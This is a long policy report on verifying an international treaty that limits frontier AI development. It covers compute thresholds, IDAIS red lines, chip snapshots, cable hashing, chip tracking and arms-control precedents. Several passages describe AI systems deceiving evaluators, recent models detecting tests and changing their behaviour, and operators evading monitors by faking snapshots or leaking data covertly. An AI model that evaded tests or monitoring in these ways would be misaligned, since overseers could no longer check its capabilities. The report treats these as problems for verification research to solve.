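# Can verification distinguish permitted AI research from prohibited frontier development?

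## What inspectors would have to tell apart

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. Researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements that would stop companies and governments from building AI systems more capable than any that exist (frontier development) while leaving most other uses of AI alone. A signatory that cannot check on the others has reason to assume they are cheating and to cheat too. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore treats verification as the major obstacle to a deal.

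Permitted and prohibited AI work can use exactly the same equipment. A company with a data center full of H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can use them to answer customers' questions on Monday, adapt an existing model to medical records on Tuesday, and start training a prohibited system on Wednesday. The staff and much of the code stay the same too. The company is the prover, the party that has to show it complies. The verifier, the party that checks, sees racks, cables and high electricity use.

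### What the chips might be doing

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, builds a model from scratch. Software feeds the model text one fragment (a token) at a time, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

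"Post-training" covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than pretraining. If a hospital trains an existing model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of clinical notes, the same rule gives about 4×10^19 FLOP, roughly one part in 24,000 of the pretraining run above. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and the software strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, which can take a great deal of computation.

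Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. It needs only the first two of the six operations, but a popular service runs continuously. A thousand H100s answering questions for a month, if kept as busy as they would be in training, also perform about 10^24 operations. So a verifier who knew only how much arithmetic a data center had done could not tell whether it was used for training or inference.

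Algorithmic research is the search for better network designs, training procedures and data. Researchers usually try ideas on small models first. The result may be a page of code or just the knowledge that something works, and the number of FLOP they used is a poor guide to how much it matters.

### Limits on training computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The treaty's main rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a run needs approval or is illegal.

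The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

Article IV sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Article II defines post-training to include any training of a model that predates the agreement. Without that clause, a developer could train an existing model with another 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Because anyone can download many of these models, they do not think a treaty could stop people from using them, but they think it could stop large modifications.

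Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly published weights, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. Under these rules, a company could still run the model and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP (2.5 percent of what the model took to build), though it would need approval for anything over 10^22. Training an equivalent model from scratch would be illegal. An inspector might find all of these jobs on the same machines. Neither article has a rule for adding up successive post-training runs on one model. Negotiators would surely want one, because ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP come close to the 10^24 ceiling.

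Legality under the draft treaty depends on purpose as well as compute. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP. A large medical model might then be legal when a general chatbot of the same size is not, and inspectors would have to judge which one they were looking at.

To make secret training harder, the draft also restricts where chips may be kept. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format. Any group of connected or co-located chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed this limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed it by accident.

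Dividing a FLOP threshold by the speed of the largest allowed cluster gives the time that cluster would need to reach it. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so one H100 realistically runs at about 40 percent of its rated speed, or 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. A thousand H100s perform 4×10^17 FLOP per second and would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

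| Training computation | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ceiling) | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 4×10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 20 years | 116 days | 28 hours |

The right-hand column is somewhat optimistic, since very large clusters lose more time to coordination. Scher and colleagues assume faster computation, using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent of rated speed, and find that 16 chips need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On either set of figures, someone with a small unmonitored cluster can reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would take unusually long.

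Large sites raise a different worry because an operator with 100,000 H100s could start a banned run in the evening and pass 10^24 FLOP by morning. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to stop such a run, and Scher and colleagues ask for continuous monitoring at every declared site.

### Red lines on what a system can do

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use computation, measured in FLOP, as a proxy. How well this proxy tracks capability is disputed. Others have tried to specify the capabilities directly.

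The best-known attempt comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that has brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which sets five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or upgrade itself without people's express approval and help. No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power. No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely to cross, or capable of crossing, the other four lines.

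To check whether a system has crossed one of these lines, a verifier has to examine the model itself, whereas for a compute threshold she would examine a data center. She can't do this until the model is at least partly trained, and by then the developer may already have done what the agreement was meant to prevent. The deception line is especially hard to check, because a system that crosses it can fool the people testing it.

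The scientists in Beijing saw some of this. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and asked for ways to measure the red lines before any system was likely to cross them. They also wanted governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so they saw the two approaches as compatible. Later that year, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the Venice participants asked developers to show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. The July 2025 Shanghai meeting ended with a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

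The latest statement, from London in April 2026, is narrower. Its text, which appears in English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), deals mainly with criminals and other non-state groups who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories ask governments and developers to agree on a legal compact with thresholds of cyberattack capability that would trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delayed release. Because these thresholds limit release, a company that trained a system above them and kept it in-house would not obviously be in breach.

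### Bans on kinds of research

A cap on FLOP does not stop anyone from finding training methods that need less compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a cap like MIRI's as his model and concedes that it would not pause AI development by itself, because better algorithms and data would keep improving the systems below it. MIRI's thresholds also leave plenty of room for experiments. One unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, which is enough for twenty separate runs just under 10^22, and the owner would not have to report any of them.

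Scher and colleagues therefore add a list of restricted research. It covers training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to build, and methods for spreading training across many sites or evading the thresholds. It also covers advances in AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs, partly because a data center with better chips draws less power and is easier to hide. The technical body would divide this research into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modeling or medical diagnosis would stay legal so long as it did not advance general capabilities.

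That last condition is hard to apply. A team working on rare diseases has few scans to learn from, so it has good reason to look for a method that needs less data. If the method also works on language models, the team has done restricted research unintentionally and with very little computing. Scher and colleagues anticipate such accidents and propose a secure channel for reporting them. Checking for deliberate violations would depend heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and embedded auditors.

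Some campaigners would draw the boundary around recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), released during the UN General Assembly in September, three civil society groups urged governments to limit it. More than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders had warned in a July statement that they "could be close to automating AI research," according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

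Inspectors enforcing a ban of this kind would have to examine inference, which they can mostly ignore under a compute threshold. An AI agent that designs training experiments runs on the same chips, in much the same way, as one that writes accounting software. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they set the problem aside because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very much. The July warning suggests that this reason will not hold for much longer.

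### The politics in late 2026

Legislators and heads of government have now taken up the subject, but in little detail. *Reason* reported in November 2026 that U.S. Representative Greg Casar had called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A month earlier, about 400 researchers had called for an international body to enforce AI safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

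The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions made with AI. Nine days later, neither side had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

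Even the vocabulary is unsettled. In the announcements of the September agreement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue." Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, including chatbots. By contrast, MIRI's draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

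## The case that computing records can show compliance

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. The chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and they need buildings with large power supplies. Proponents of verification conclude that inspectors can ask what each large group of chips did and investigate any unexplained chip time, without having to judge whether an idea is dangerous. Chips would be easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which are small enough to hide on a memory stick.

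Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research organization, divide the job into four checks. A verifier has to confirm that:

- the prover did the declared work as stated, and didn't invent the records;
- this work has the properties the rules require, such as staying under a compute threshold;
- the declared data centers did nothing else on a large scale;
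- there are no large clusters that nobody declared.

A cheater has to evade only one of these checks and will choose the easiest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check will catch it. A clever cheater might also spread a violation across several checks. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4×10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so the smallest runs that MIRI would ban are below the scale these methods are meant for.

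### Checking that the declared work is real

Most of the methods derive from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit assumes a prover that is willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to follow them.

While a model is training, each chip holds some of its weights in memory. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in software, copy those weights at random moments, about once every ten days in his worked example. An operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. The operator keeps the copy, and the firmware computes a hash of it, a short string that serves as a fingerprint, and stores the hash where the operator can't change it. Anyone can use the hash to check whether a file matches the copy, but not to reconstruct the copy itself.

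The operator must also keep a record of every training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes, and asks which declared run produced each snapshot. A match by luck is effectively impossible, because even a small part of a model has more than 2^1,000,000 possible sets of weights.

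Repeating the whole training run to check the record would take as much computation as the original. The verifier instead picks a few checkpoints, trains from each on the declared data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. She can't expect an exact match because small hardware differences make otherwise identical runs diverge. Shavit adapted this procedure from proof of learning, a 2021 technique for settling who owns a model.

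Shavit's version, a kind of proof of training, is harder to make secure than one meant for ownership disputes. A forger in an ownership dispute has the finished model but doesn't know how it was trained, while a government hiding a banned run does know, and might use more computation to fake the record than it used for the run. Researchers had already fooled the original checks by the time Shavit wrote, and he left a provably secure and efficient method as an open problem. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for deceptive code and data among the main unsolved problems.

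Shavit suggests ways to make forgery harder. Developers could register their data and settings before training, when they don't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This doesn't obviously work for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its training data as it goes. Developers could also be required to start every run from random weights generated by a known procedure, so that they couldn't pass off one long run as many short ones. But fine-tuning starts from an already trained model, so its record would also have to cover the run that built that model, and a hospital that downloaded the model from the internet won't have that part of the record.

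### Checking its properties

With an authentic record, the verifier can count the FLOP, search the data for forbidden material and test the finished model. However, no developer wants to hand its weights and code to a rival government. Shavit proposed a neutral data center that both sides help to secure, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) later proposed one too. The developer brings in its files, which have to match the hashes. Agreed programs examine them, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" leaves the data center. Some AI chips already offer a smaller version of this, called confidential computing, in which the hardware hides each party's data from the other and certifies which program ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of safety tests with Anthropic.

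Counting FLOP is easier than establishing a model's properties. Scher and Thiergart warn in the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the science of testing models may be too immature to establish many important properties. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of that report adds that capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

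Rules on research methods are also difficult to verify, because a fixed program can't easily recognize a new training technique. Baker and colleagues considered human auditors, who might remember trade secrets, and AI auditors, whose memory the parties could erase. They didn't know when AI auditors would be reliable enough.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

An honest record of one training run does not show what else the cluster did. Compute accounting addresses this by checking that declared, permitted work explains all the computation the cluster could have performed. Shavit's method does this by random sampling.

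Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to 2×10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's limit. Only snapshots from the second half of the run prove a violation, since the run was under the limit until then. If the second half takes 30 days, it needs at least 386 chips, even if they run at full rated speed. Each of them has a 95 percent chance of taking a snapshot during that month, so about one in 270 of the operator's chips would hold proof of the violation. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would need to examine roughly 630 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

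He estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP would raise the number of inspectors needed to about 2,300, on the same assumptions.

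Two assumptions in this scheme are shaky. The first is that inspectors know which chips should hold snapshots. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from monitoring, and a developer trying to cheat would want to use the exempt chips.

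The other is that the chips are trustworthy. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features that record, report or limit how a chip is used, and RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both published studies of them in 2024. In one version, offline licensing, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a digitally signed permit. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips could withstand an attack by a government. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020. If a hardware flaw required replacing four million H100s, that would cost about $120 billion.

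Much of the later work therefore relies on separate monitoring devices, which engineers can add to existing data centers. Power meters and other sensors can show roughly how hard the chips are working, and the verifier then asks whether the declared jobs explain that much work. A small undeclared job could go undetected within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification, which infers the type of job from signals such as power draw, too coarse to complete any of the four checks.

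Scher and Thiergart favor limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips running a chatbot only have to send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow external one could therefore answer questions but would be of little use in a large training run. The limit would leave most fine-tuning and small experiments untouched, since 128 H100s at realistic speeds perform 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days and 10^23 in about three weeks.

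*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the operator kept the original data. The verifier could later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which a neutral facility would use to repeat the computation. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false record. Each side could watch the other's equipment through passive splitters in the optical cables, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

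Nobody has tested the design in hardware yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The design is meant to keep the results of a secret training run inside the building, not to prevent the run directly. An operator could still leak information by hiding it in tiny variations in a chatbot's answers. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the chatbot's output exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

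Much smaller leaks matter for research. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could signal about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures. That is too little to move a model, but one bit is enough to report which of two training methods worked better.

### Finding clusters that nobody declared

Shavit's last step is a directory of AI chips and their owners. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the size used for efficient AI chips. Monitors could count chips at these factories and follow each one to its buyer. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Inspectors would confirm serial numbers during their random checks.

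Chips sold before the directory existed are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it. It draws about 10 megawatts and has far more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000, which has the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, yet such a site could break MIRI's ban in about a month. A group of 100 fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is the check most likely to fail as limits get lower, and that inspectors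 would then monitor only the chips that governments chose to show them.

### People who would know

Baker and colleagues group their tools into six "layers," each of which could in principle carry out all four checks. The three technical layers are security features on chips, taps on network cables, and physical sensors. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence, and they rely on how hard it is to keep many people quiet. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

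A government could try to stop its engineers from contacting inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person and show them some of their employer's declarations, so that the employees can point out anything false. Paying whistleblowers might also help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customer funds at the brokerage Merrill Lynch.

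These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that used a small, loyal and closely watched team. Automation would also leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues doubt that human sources would reliably reveal small-scale use of a frontier model, because it takes so few people, and the same presumably applies to a small research group.

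### How soon it could work

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation they require. Five need no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and aerial imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. These have precedents in other fields, but they reveal little about what software is running. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the country's permission. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need the cooperation of chipmakers, and Wasil and colleagues call such hardware a long-term goal.

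Scher and Thiergart think most of the approaches they reviewed need years of research and development, but they are still hopeful because physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, instead of waiting for chips that securely report their own location, governments could send people to count the chips and install cameras, which MIRI says could begin almost immediately. If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, they can have it switched off and check that it stays off. This gives them great confidence that the prohibited work has stopped, but it also stops permitted work.

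Access can't replace everything. Re-running declared work requires a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged in an Oxford-led report that rules on data center computation weren't yet verifiable but could become so within a few years (their summary table assumes five years of serious effort). New security features on chips would take years to spread, whereas separate devices might need only months of focused work to design, build and install. The forecast assumes that developers can split training among many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which makes it fairly robust in that respect. But it also assumes that governments badly want verification and pay for it. Eleven months after the report, the network device from Cankaya and colleagues was still a design.

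### The nuclear record

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the systems used to verify nonproliferation treaties, American-Soviet and American-Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. The strongest widely used system for each kind of agreement has no known major failure. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under these systems. The systems detected all of those attempts, but a violation that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in the record.

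Earlier systems, such as the IAEA's older safeguards, did worse. Inspectors concentrated on measuring material at nuclear sites that countries had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret facilities elsewhere. The safeguards therefore failed at the equivalent of the fourth check, finding what nobody had declared, although every weapons program involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close while under inspection, which led governments to strengthen the system. Under the newer agreements, inspectors can investigate suspect sites much more easily, often after a tip from an intelligence agency.

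Baker is optimistic only about verifying AI training that uses large numbers of specialized chips, and only if researchers and governments prepare for it. Researchers have to develop ways to inspect AI hardware that are affordable, protect secrets and resist sabotage. Governments have to set up an initial verification system, which can be incomplete as long as it has the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles.

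Baker expected that if both preparations were made, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. He also thought governments would probably tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority for them in 2023.

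## The case that AI is too broad for a verifiable line

Nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, and chemical inspectors look for substances such as sarin, but AI has no equivalent substance. Some critics of AI treaties conclude that nobody could verify whether work falls on the permitted or prohibited side of a line. Others think that inspectors could, but only with a loss of secrecy, an expense or a delay that governments may refuse to accept.

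Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, are in the first group. They consider meaningful verification against a hostile government "almost impossible." They point out that the same model might serve a lawyer, a scammer and a protein designer in a single day without any change that an inspector could count. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They also expect China to cheat, arguing that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it.

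The first argument is about how people use a finished model, which a limit on training computation would not restrict. The second is a good reason not to sign an agreement without verification, but it doesn't show that verification would fail. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips, and they admit that smugglers and cloud services already get around export controls. Closing those gaps would require tracking chips across borders, which a treaty's inspectors would also have to do.

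Several lawyers and diplomats are more hopeful. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could check limits on frontier development. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that governments have managed global risks before, such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Üzümcü used to run the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. But these precedents help only if AI shares the features that made those risks manageable.

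### Silos, fermenters and clusters

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy rely on the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely, and if integration is also high, a close look reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. They place AI there in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

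| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | What else would inspectors learn? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Usually | Little | Arms limits since the 1970s |
| Uranium enrichment plant | Only with close inspection | Little beyond the nuclear industry | Intrusive inspections |
| Fermenter | Hardly | Trade secrets of drug and food companies | A ban without inspectors |
| AI cluster | Disputed | Commercial, military and intelligence work | No agreement yet |

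Long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos and launching space rockets from large, well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

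Vaynman and Volpe want governments to deliberately separate military from civilian AI in a similar way. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that requires military systems to have distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies would join partly to keep access to lucrative markets.

However, a ban on frontier development would apply to companies and armies alike, so inspectors would mostly need to know how large a training run was, and only sometimes what it was for (if the developer claimed a medical exemption, for example). In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers large clusters promising to monitor because they are visible industrial installations. A fermenter is far less conspicuous, and it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

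Governments could also make clusters easier to tell apart, as the Soviet Union did with its rockets. Scher and Thiergart favor slow external links, which would make a group of chips used for inference physically different from one that can join a large training run.

AI's civilian and military uses remain just as integrated. One cluster may run a chatbot, analyze intelligence and plan military logistics, so its owner will worry about what inspectors might learn about all three.

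### The biological and chemical conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and still has no standing verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. Negotiators later tried and failed to add inspections. Daley attributes the failure partly to the technology and partly to ordinary disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

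The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger. Governments declare their relevant chemical plants and any weapons stocks, and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, although none ever has.

The chemical industry is inspected even though it is as much a part of civilian life as biotechnology, so civilian integration alone doesn't rule out inspections. But chemical weapons have only a small role in most armed forces, so inspectors at a chemical plant would learn little about the country's military. They might learn trade secrets, which companies insisted on protecting. AI clusters are more sensitive because armed forces use AI for many purposes.

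*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) studies 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and recommends an AI inspectorate modeled on the OPCW. It acknowledges that the inspectorate's job would be harder. Sarin has no civilian use, so chemical inspectors only have to establish whether it is present, whereas AI inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A compute threshold would spare them that judgment if compute is a good enough guide to danger.

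The right of challenge has gone unused, which is also a warning for an AI treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments don't invoke such rights against a violator backed by a great power, and in an AI treaty the most likely suspects would be great powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing data trigger inspections automatically, so no government has to make an accusation. A great power could still refuse to admit inspectors, but its refusal would at least be public.

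Staffing would be difficult too. International arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect projects above some level of capability or computing and restrict what they deployed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also called for an international institution, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

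The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that don't comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would apply the same principle to advanced chips. He sees the American chip export controls of October 2022 as the start of such a system.

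Vaynman and Volpe call the IAEA approach "fundamentally flawed" for the large general-purpose models that AI companies build. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn almost nothing about the host country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors of an AI model would probably need its algorithms, training data and details of how its owner uses it. That access could expose both military systems and trade secrets.

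Another objection, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), is that AI has no boundary between civilian and military work comparable to the one in nuclear technology, where a country can run power plants without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The nuclear boundary is less clear than this suggests, because France reprocesses fuel from civilian reactors, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

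Nuclear inspectors have material to measure, though. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would let inspectors at a data center tell them apart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, adds that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that anyone can copy a model's weights once they are released, which nobody can do with plutonium. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies the closest precedent for international export controls on a category of software as a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, to list "intrusion software."

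Recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behavior, a problem no nuclear inspector has faced. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve it. This is a serious objection to red lines on capability, but it matters much less for a count of chips or FLOP.

Most defenders of the nuclear model no longer claim that AI itself resembles uranium. They still defend the principle of controlling a scarce physical input and the bargain behind IAEA safeguards, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection in return for civilian nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues likewise present monitoring as a way for countries to keep using their AI chips. The stored fingerprints of weights and data traffic described earlier would provide the traces that computation doesn't leave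 by itself.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools. She rates a shared database of public information about AI models and hardware as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, and mandatory lists of the hardware in each data center as low in feasibility because only a central body with legal powers could demand them. Compute accounting, the most useful of these tools, would need those lists, so it has to wait for an agreement.

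### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older ones that took far more computation to train.

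Better algorithms steadily weaken a fixed compute limit. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach a given capability. After three years, a run at a limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. To hold capabilities at their original level, a treaty would have to lower its limit to about 3.7×10^22 FLOP, an amount sixteen H100s can perform in a little over two months.

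A second way around the limit is to use more computation at inference. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more computation. Daley points out that the extra computation can add capabilities without a new training run, so a developer could improve its system while complying with every limit on training.

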